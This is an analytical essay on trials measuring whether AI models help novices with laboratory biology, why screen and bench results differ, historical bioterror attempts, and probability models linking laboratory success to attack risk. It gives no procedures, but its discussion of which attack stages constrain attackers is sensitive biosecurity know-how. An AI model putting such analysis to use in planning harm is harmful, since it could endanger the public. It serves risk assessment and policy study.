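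The virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% for the control arm and 40% for the arm with a model. They mainly overestimated how many beginners could do the work unaided, and they expected the smallest relative gain from a model, about a third. The superforecasters came close on the control arm, at 8%, but expected that rate to double with a model. The differences among the three groups may be due to chance, since none was statistically significant.

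The team running the trial was surprised too. It had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. It had assumed that models would help most with DNA assembly, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and would barely affect cell culture, raising success from 53% to 58%. Instead, the largest gain was in cell culture, and DNA assembly was the only task on which the LLM arm did worse.

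These misjudgements show how little anyone knew about novices' performance in a laboratory, with or without AI. Writing for METR (2026), Righetti says that this had been a major point of disagreement, and that the trial is informative partly because it established a baseline. If a later trial found that, say, 20% of novices succeeded with a model, the result would now be much easier to interpret.

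The surprising results changed forecasts of the final outcome only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave somewhat lower estimates than the rest, and theirs also fell only modestly, from 0.18% to 0.10%. Most forecasters seem to have thought the risk depended largely on things the trial did not measure.

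Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a hypothetical fivefold gain in the laboratory led forecasters to a little more than double their estimate of the risk. This is one of the few numerical estimates of how success in an uplift trial relates to mass harm, but it is the opinion of people who had just misjudged the trial.

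The forecasters expected 7% of the LLM arm to succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those are modest gains, and Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

The other published trial with detailed results is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, dated December 2025, describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, which OpenAI provided. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

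One of the five people in the control arm and three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt. After two attempts, the totals were three and four. (The report's text mentions only one extra success in the control arm on the second attempt, but its results table shows two.) A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from two control participants and three ChatGPT users. These last counts are the fairest summary, since the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein.

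If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to it as three successes against two half the time, and one at least as favourable as the first-attempt result about a quarter of the time. With five people per arm, the ChatGPT arm would need at least four more successes than the control arm for a one-sided test to show a significant difference. Even if the true success rates were 20% without ChatGPT and 60% with it, a trial this size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven.

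The staff also helped participants who got stuck. An expert might suggest another prompt or briefly explain how to proceed before a second attempt. This made sense in a pilot because it let the researchers watch people attempt more of the procedure. But it gave the control arm advice that an isolated attacker would not have, which may have made the arms more alike.

The pilot was more useful for learning how the help went wrong. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and mostly fell back on its written answers. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided this problem, but users complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down. With only a handful of participants, the pilot could show that such failures happen but could not measure how often.

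The Los Alamos researchers recommend that later trials use a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, since a model has little room to help with a task that most people manage unaided. Active Site's core tasks came close to that standard, but nearly everyone with a model failed them too. A very hard task is good for detecting whether a model turns beginners into competent technicians, but bad for detecting smaller benefits.

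They also recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing the previous one. Active Site did this only in part, because people who failed at cell culture never got to try virus production. If they had, the trial could have used all 153 participants to measure how much the models helped with virus production.

Their rule for choosing the number of participants is less convincing. It sets the size of the group given an AI model to the inverse of the probability that an attacker would stop using AI after a recent failure, so a 1% probability means 100 people. The aim is to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one.

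### Other pilots and newer trials

Hong and colleagues cite the Los Alamos pilot and hands-on work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. They describe these earlier studies as having ten or fewer participants, covering a short period, or both. Studies on that scale can test equipment and instructions and reveal common mistakes, but they can measure uplift only if it is enormous.

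AISI has nevertheless announced stronger findings than Active Site's. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news article about AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an LLM. The article also reports that non-experts with access to models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

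The two results may not conflict with Active Site's. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol. AISI did test feasibility in a real laboratory, but the figure does not mean that five times as many novices carried the protocol out. The claim that novices can succeed with an LLM also holds in Active Site's trial, where 14 people with a model produced a virus. Nine people without one did too, so the claim does not by itself show uplift.

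As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published randomised laboratory trials that tested 2026 models or recruited experienced scientists. Active Site's participants used models several generations older than Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's Righetti proposed running such trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers use at each release, noting that four frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

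Righetti does not think money is the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. But it took four people more than a year of full attention, and few teams have the skills to run one. Most of the cost is fixed, so letting participants use an additional model adds little. Comparing models would cost more because each would need its own group of participants.

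Trials with experts would be harder still. Scientists are more difficult to recruit than students, and a trial of new research has no established procedure to judge success against. These trials would also need closer oversight, because experts are better able to misuse what they learn. Righetti argues for piloting such designs now. Active Site has said that its method could extend to PhD students and to chemistry, and that it intends to repeat the trial as models improve.

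## Why results on a screen and at the bench differ

In 2025, two groups of novices used much the same AI models in separate trials. Those who answered questions and did computing tasks gained a great deal, while those who worked in Active Site's laboratory gained modestly at most. No other published trials come as close to a direct comparison of on-screen and laboratory results. One pair of results can't show how well the first kind predicts the second, but both teams kept detailed records that help explain the gap.

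### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did two sets of longer computing tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to only one of these two conditions.

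Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise. People with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the ordinary safeguards on. Everyone recorded a best guess every half-hour. Scores tended to rise over time for people with models but barely moved for people without them, so more time would probably not have closed the gap.

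The trial's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, they averaged 27.7%, against 5.1% for those with only the internet. On questions about handling human pathogens, the averages were 41.3% and 10.4%.

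The exception was the 13-hour virology exercise, where people with models averaged 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the method they needed, so nobody had to search for it. The exercise was also the closest in subject to the work in Active Site's laboratory. The result is weak evidence, because only about 15 people took part and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea that the models helped mostly by finding information.

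Four of the sets also had scores from experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most sets, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

The models often did better still when they worked alone. On questions about molecular biology methods, they scored 49.2% by themselves, compared with 25.3% for novices who used them. The researchers gave each model only the question, with no examples or follow-up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found some of its questions posted online, so the novices may have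 contributed less than the scores suggest.

Six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people. Alternating the conditions prevents differences in talent between two groups from distorting the comparison, but another ten people might not have used the models equally well. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, so the group were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

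### Why 4.16 and 1.42 are not comparable

The laboratory trial's best-known estimate is that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Comparing this directly with 4.16 exaggerates the difference between screen and bench, because Zhang and colleagues give the confidence interval for 4.16 as that of an odds ratio. An odds ratio divides the odds of a correct answer with a model (the chance of being right over the chance of being wrong) by the odds without one. By their adjusted estimate, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so a novice with a model was roughly three and a half times as likely to answer correctly.

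The odds ratios for the five laboratory tasks, calculated from the number of people who succeeded at each, run from about 0.8 to 1.8. These are all well below the on-screen odds ratio of 4.16, so the choice of ratio explains only a small part of the gap.

The marking scheme probably accounts for more. In three of the question sets, people had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole selection was right. Suppose a list has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 61% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole list right about 5% of the time. If a model raises the rate for single statements to 81%, that figure rises to about 28%. Accuracy on single statements has improved by a third, but the score has risen more than fivefold, about as much as it did on the virology questions. Participants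 with models also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so the models did help, but the apparent size of the benefit depended heavily on the marking.

The control groups' success rates also differ, so the risk ratio cannot exceed about 20 in the computer trial or 1.8 for cell culture in the laboratory.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, suggests asking of any AI safety test what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Participants in the computer trial answered questions that experts had already framed, while those in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask, judge the reply and then do the work. A model could raise scores on the computer test by a large factor and still have little effect on laboratory results, even if both teams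 had used the same ratio and the same marking.

### Tacit knowledge

The most familiar explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied how people learn to make nuclear weapons. They define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so can copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't convey it. In a biology laboratory, it includes knowing how to keep samples sterile and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy.

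Sociologists and political scientists have used the history of weapons programmes to argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) uses past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, to challenge the common belief that knowledge about biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. A later book by the same author, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with scientists from both countries. It argues that specialised knowledge matters more for biological weapons than for others, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, and that lack of this knowledge is the greatest barrier.

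NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* reaches a similar conclusion from a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. A militarily useful weapon required more than money, recipes, equipment and buildings, because some of the necessary skill existed only in the experience of the people who had worked on it. The organisation around those people also mattered. According to ISSF's roundtable on the book, hosted by the international security forum, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to focus on following "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results.

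This history is good evidence that written instructions weren't enough for those programmes. It is less clear how far that applies to a novice with a chatbot. The programmes employed trained scientists, which a lone novice can't do, but they were also trying to build weapons that met military standards, and some of their problems came from bureaucracy that a lone novice wouldn't face. Dennis asks in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* how important tacit knowledge is "to the task" of making a weapon, and the answer depends on which task is meant.

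In October 2026, SecureBio staff published a rebuttal, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026). They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that have little in common, and they distinguish three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge is spread across a team.

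Jia and colleagues then arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that diagnosing undocumented failures is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the foundational skills, so lack of laboratory experience gives much less protection than people assume.

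Two figures have been cited as evidence that the foundational skills are common. The United States awarded some 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biology. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone, because most students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who can spot a mistake.

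The laboratory trial is better evidence on this point because its participants had no teacher, and it partly supports the rebuttal. Even without a model, most people succeeded at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues write that this challenges the assumption that people need a mentor to learn such work. But few people in either arm finished all the core tasks, so learning the basic techniques was not enough for most novices to complete the full set.

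The pattern across tasks is harder to reconcile with tacit knowledge as the main explanation. If models failed in the laboratory because they can't teach manual skill, they should have helped least with cell culture, which depends on touch and observation, and most with DNA assembly, which begins with a choice made entirely on a computer. The opposite happened, though the differences may be due to chance. The results give no sign that the models stopped helping once manual work began. Active Site concluded that the models seemed to give modest help with tasks that involve tacit knowledge.

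Tacit knowledge could still have limited the models indirectly. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the LLM arm rated it above any single model. A hand movement may be easier to learn by watching it than by reading about it. Because both arms could watch the same videos, the models had less to add.

Some tacit knowledge can also be made explicit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models turned experts' unspoken knowledge into written guidelines, which novices then used to respond to students' mistakes. The experiment was about tutoring, a skill that consists largely of choosing what to say. The same approach might work for the "weak" kind of laboratory knowledge, but it's hard to see how it could replace muscle memory.

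### Getting the best out of a model

A second explanation is that the novices didn't get all the help the models could have given. The computer trial gives direct evidence for this, since on several sets the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

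In the laboratory, people in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they weren't ignoring the models. But their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret them. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

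Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. We would give this finding less weight because the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with heavier users having anywhere from about 30% lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds. Participants also weren't assigned to heavy or light use, and people who are stuck have more reason to ask questions, which would hide a benefit from asking them.

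The two trials also differ in what a novice had to do to get good help. In the computer trial, novices could copy a question that an expert had written in the right technical terms. In the laboratory trial, they had to work out their own questions from the goal, the equipment and whatever had just gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer, whereas trained scientists can do both. That may be why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the novices in the laboratory.

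Users of newer models still need to know what to ask. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. (This test is separate from LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions used in the computer trial.) The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the grading criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A novice working alone, unlike an expert, probably could not supply that hint.

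The criteria reflect what one laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Even so, a test that supplies the right question will overstate how much the same model helps a novice.

The laboratory participants might have done better with more than four hours of training in using LLMs. Luca Righetti of METR says one problem future trials still have to solve is how novices can learn to get good help from new models. No published laboratory trial has compared trained and untrained users, so nobody knows how much better the LLM arm could have done.

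### Wrong advice

Better use of a model helps only if the model's advice is right. Copying the model's answer was a good strategy in the computer trial, but in DNA assembly it could have ruined weeks of work. Righetti also asks how researchers can go through hundreds of pages of conversation to find the bad advice. A team from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt in November 2026.

Rodriguez and colleagues studied the first stage of DNA assembly, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This stage needs no manual skill. The researchers expected the models to be good at it, and they could check each participant's choices against a laboratory notebook.

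Rodriguez and colleagues found that fewer people had passed this stage than the original analysis suggested. Of the 77 people in the LLM arm, 60 requested materials, and the original team counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the obstacle seemed to be the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong combination of materials, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method, which left 29 people whose work could have succeeded.

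| People counted in the LLM arm | Number | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 77 | 12 | 16% |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| First counted as choosing correctly | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Used a workable combination in the last attempt | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The estimated success rate for the hands-on work therefore rises from 21% to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, and they are right to be cautious, because the 29 people were not a random sample. Someone careful enough to choose the right materials was probably also more careful at the bench. The other 31 people might have succeeded less often even if they had started with a workable combination. If they had succeeded at half the rate of the 29, the success rate for all 60 would have been about 31%. If none of them had succeeded, it would have been 20%.

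Using the last attempt probably also pushes the figure up. A person who chose correctly, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong combination would count as having chosen badly, even though the first failure was hands-on. A person who succeeded could not drop out of the 29 this way. Even without these problems, the sample is so small that 12 successes out of 29 would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

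The reanalysis changes the explanation of the failures more than the size of the hands-on obstacle. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. In their last attempt, 31 of those 48 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. Another 17 people in the arm never requested materials. Both bad choices and failures that better choices would not have prevented were therefore common enough to matter a great deal.

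The recount covered only the LLM arm, so it is limited evidence about uplift. Wrong advice from a model is a good explanation for why someone with a model failed. To explain why people with models did no better than people without them, it would help to know how many people in the control arm chose workable combinations. If the control arm made just as many wrong choices, the models were failing to help, but if it made fewer, the models may have misled people. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that count had the same weakness that the notebooks later exposed.

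A rough calculation suggests that these errors explain only part of the gap. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the control arm, for an odds ratio of about 2.1. That is well above the actual result, which was below 1, but only half the odds ratio in the computer trial, even with the most generous estimate of hands-on success.

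### What better models do and do not prove

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants in 2025. The older models were also much more likely to make mistakes when prompted poorly. Poor elicitation therefore caused some of the wrong advice, and both problems may shrink as models improve. The team expects that future trials with more advanced models could show greater uplift.

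Other evidence suggests that results from 2025 may be out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains on biology tests are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures that newer models no longer show.

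None of this proves that a novice would now succeed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues started with mistakes they knew the older models had made. Newer models will tend to look better on such a list even if they make different mistakes elsewhere, because nobody has yet looked for those mistakes over a long laboratory project. A correct answer also helps only if the novice asks for it, believes it and carries it out, and 17 people failed even after choosing a workable combination.

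Routine laboratory evidence is also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 partly for this reason. Tests built from charts and images that scientists chose for publication may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of ordinary work. A novice would bring that kind of material to a model and might describe it badly.

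We think wrong advice is the explanation with the best direct support for the DNA assembly result, and poor elicitation is the best-supported explanation for the gap between novices and models on the computer tasks. A lack of tacit knowledge probably explains some of the failures at the bench, but the trial doesn't show that it limited what models could contribute. SecureBio staff worked on the computer trial, the rebuttal and the reanalysis, so their shared view doesn't come from three independent teams.

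A future laboratory trial could distinguish between these explanations by adding two groups. One would receive a correct written procedure for the harmless task, and the other would use the model with an expert writing the prompts. If novices failed even with the correct procedure, the obstacle would be the hands-on work. If they succeeded with the procedure but not with the expert's prompts, the problem would be the model's advice. If the expert's prompts alone raised the success rate, the 2025 novices probably asked the wrong questions.

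## From laboratory success to an attack

Suppose a future trial shows clearly that a model helps beginners with laboratory work. To conclude that the model also makes an attack more likely, someone would have to accept at least five further premises:

1. The participants resemble the people who would attempt an attack.
2. They worked under conditions like an attacker's.
3. The trial's tasks are among the steps that hold attackers back.
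4. Nothing at the other steps cancels the help.
5. When more people are able to attack, more attacks happen.

Each premise can be partly true, and the ways in which they fail don't all push in the same direction.

### Two real attempts

The trials can be compared with very few real attempts. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread airborne biological weapons: the programme run by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001.

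Aum had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that it never produced a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Its chemical programme was more successful. The cult's nerve agent attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to the news report *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011).

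Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. They found several problems with the biological work. The lead biologist was a virologist with little experience of the organisms the cult was trying to grow. Other microbes contaminated the cultures, and delivery failed repeatedly. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader. Although the police were "remarkably lax", their occasional actions made the cult suspend its programmes several times.

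A trial like Active Site's covers only part of this list. A model might have supplied some of the knowledge the biologist lacked and helped trace the contamination, and novices in the trial faced similar problems. The trial had no equivalent of the delivery failures, the false progress reports or the police.

Rosenau takes Aum's failure as a sign that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than people often claim. But Rosenau also argues that cults may be the groups least suited to such work. If so, Aum's failure is weaker evidence of how hard an attack would be for a better-run group. Fox News, reporting on the CNAS study, describes persistence as the key to Aum's success with the nerve agent, because terrorists need time for trial and error.

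The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. No court tested that conclusion. Ivins, who denied involvement, killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from.

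If the official account is right, the attacker was a career specialist who already had a workplace, materials and a legitimate reason to use both. No published uplift trial appears to have tested anyone in that position. The attack also fell far short of mass casualties, though the attacker may not have intended them.

Scientists seem to have done the work in both cases. But two cases can't show how often untrained people try, since beginners who give up may go unnoticed.

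### Participants and conditions

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. An attacker has a stronger reason to succeed, but that doesn't make them more competent. Rosenau writes that a cult's paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Students who attend 37 of 39 sessions may well be better laboratory workers than most people who want to commit mass murder.

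*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses past plots, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long an attacker would keep going. Among people who spend at least a month on an attempt, Righetti expects about 32% to continue for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. The people surveyed gave similar figures for the first six months but thought only about 1% would last two years. Because the evidence is thin, Righetti also looked at how long people keep up diets and gym memberships, as a sanity check.

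Active Site's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and the rules barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions. Righetti estimates that about a third of serious attackers would put in three times as much effort. The trial is a poor guide to what those people could do, with or without a model. Righetti instead concludes from the same figures that a model would have to help less persistent attackers succeed before it raised the overall success rate much, because most attackers would quit within three to six months.

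Paying people to attend also hides any help that a model gives by keeping discouraged attackers going.

Neither Active Site nor Los Alamos tested teams. Colleagues can divide the work and catch one another's mistakes, so a team would probably succeed more often than one person. It is harder to guess whether a model would help a team more than it would help one person. A team with its own specialist needs a model less, but the specialist can also ask it better questions.

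Each difference between a trial and an attack can affect both how often people succeed and how much the model appears to help, but not necessarily in the same way.

| In the laboratory trials | Success rate, compared with a real attempt | Measured help from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers provide the workplace and supplies | Too high | Too low, if a model could also help people obtain them |
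| Tasks are separate and partly simplified | Too high | Could go either way |
| Time is short | Too low for persistent attackers | Could go either way |
| Participants work alone and cannot ask other people for help | Too low | Too high, if other people could give the same help |
| Models have no safety classifiers | Too high in the model arm | Too high, unless attackers can get an unprotected model |
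| Models are from 2025 or earlier, and users have little practice | Too low in the model arm | Too low |
| Nobody has to hide | Too high | Could go either way |

More time, for example, might let the control arm catch up, or it might let people with a model turn partial progress into success.

One suggested remedy for the unrealistic limits on outside help is to give both arms everything a real attacker could use, including forums and email, but give only one of them the model, so that the model remains the only difference between them. But an attacker who asks people for help risks exposure, and might prefer a chatbot for that reason. Volunteers don't face that risk, so a trial that allows email could understate the model's usefulness to an attacker.

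Trials also test a model as it is at the time of the trial, but Righetti, writing for METR, notes that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

For a lone beginner, finishing a trial's tasks is almost certainly easier than completing an attack, because an attacker has more to do and fewer resources. It is much less clear whether the trials overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker.

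### The stages that trials leave out

Laboratory trials start after an attacker would already have formed the intent, obtained materials and set up a workplace. They end before scale or delivery becomes an issue, and participants never have to keep their work secret.

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed separate procedures without joining them into one project. The researchers warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a working laboratory or finished a whole project without more expertise or resources.

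The omitted stages matter most if they are the ones that usually stop attackers. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and identified nine factors that make biological weapons rare. Olvera concluded that the weapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people fear.

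Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single obstacle blocks every attempt. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that removing one lets more attempts through but not all of them. If they are right, help in the laboratory raises the risk by an amount that depends on the other obstacles.

### A chain of probabilities

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat an attack as a chain of *N* steps that the attacker has to pass. Let *p*₁ be the chance of passing the first step, and let each later *p* be the chance of passing that step for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

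*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 30% chance of obtaining materials and a workplace, 5% of succeeding in the laboratory, 20% of scaling up, 20% of delivering the weapon and 50% of staying undetected. Multiplying these gives a 0.03% chance of a successful attack, or three in 10,000 attempts.

| Change (all numbers invented) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Compared with no change |
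|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03% | 1 |
| Laboratory success doubles to 10% | 0.06% | 2 |
| Every stage becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Laboratory success doubles, but the chance of staying undetected halves | 0.03% | 1 |
| Laboratory success doubles, but delivery works only once in 10,000 tries | 0.00003% | 0.001 |

In this model, doubling laboratory success doubles the chance of an attack, so a trial's risk ratio also applies to the real outcome. The difference in percentage points becomes much smaller, because five extra successes per 100 people in the laboratory translate to three extra attacks per 10,000 attempts.

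A modest improvement at every stage raises the chance of a successful attack more than doubling the success rate at one stage, but a laboratory trial would measure only the laboratory improvement and so understate the total. However, if an attacker's conversations with the model alert its developer, the loss of secrecy may cancel the gain in the laboratory. And if delivery is nearly impossible, doubling the laboratory success rate still leaves the chance of a successful attack at only 3 in 10 million.

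Improving the hardest stage can raise the overall chance of success the most. If the laboratory work were certain to succeed, that chance would rise twentyfold, to 0.6%, whereas perfect secrecy would only double it. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most.

The calculation so far assumes that every attacker has the same chance of passing each stage, but people who are good at one stage are often good at others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of attackers are capable and pass each of five stages 60% of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 15%, and using it for all five stages gives a chance of success of 0.15⁵, or about 8 in 100,000. The actual chance is about 8 in 1,000, roughly 100 times higher, and the capable tenth account for nearly all the successes.

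The risk ratio from a novice trial can therefore be a poor guide to the change in the overall chance of an attack. If a model doubled laboratory success among the less capable attackers and did not help the more capable ones, the risk ratio in a novice trial would be 2, but the overall chance of an attack would rise by only a thousandth of its previous value. If the model instead raised the capable group's laboratory success from 60% to 72%, the overall chance would rise by almost a fifth.

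The less capable attackers' share of successes also depends on the number of stages. In this example, they account for about 0.1% of successes with five stages, 20% with two, and 60% with one. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in a more general model, in which most actors are weak, a few are very powerful, and the chance of passing a step rises with an actor's power. They conclude that a powerful actor would probably be behind any given event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

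Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that one stage beyond the ordinary laboratory work is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier stages, so poorly resourced attackers could not pass it however much laboratory help they had. Montague adds that AI would not make this stage easier, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data. If this is right, novice trials measure something that hardly affects the risk of the worst attacks. But the figures come from general reasoning, not measurement, and the argument is about agents new to science. It is weaker for an attacker who copies a known agent.

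### From ability to attempts

The expected number of attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. With two attempts a year and the invented 0.03% chance of success, we would expect one attack in about 1,700 years. If a model doubled the chance of success and tripled the number of attempts, we would expect one in about 280 years. An uplift trial can provide evidence only about the change in the chance of success, because the organisers decide who takes part.

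Greater ability might well lead to more attempts. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of this kind of terrorism is that it is technically difficult, which is partly why few people try. But an attack also requires intent. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for an attempt. About a fifth of them could already do the laboratory work, but only about three in ten million would try in a given year.

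Attackers can also change their plans. Aum turned to chemical weapons after its biological work failed. If a model made biological weapons easier to produce, some people might switch to them from guns or explosives, and the harm could grow even if the number of attackers did not. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* argues that trees of fixed probabilities are not enough to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions. Defenders adapt too, so a chain calculated from last year's probabilities may overstate or understate the risk.

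Righetti's report uses a hypothetical trial result to model the risk of an attack in which one to five people build a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

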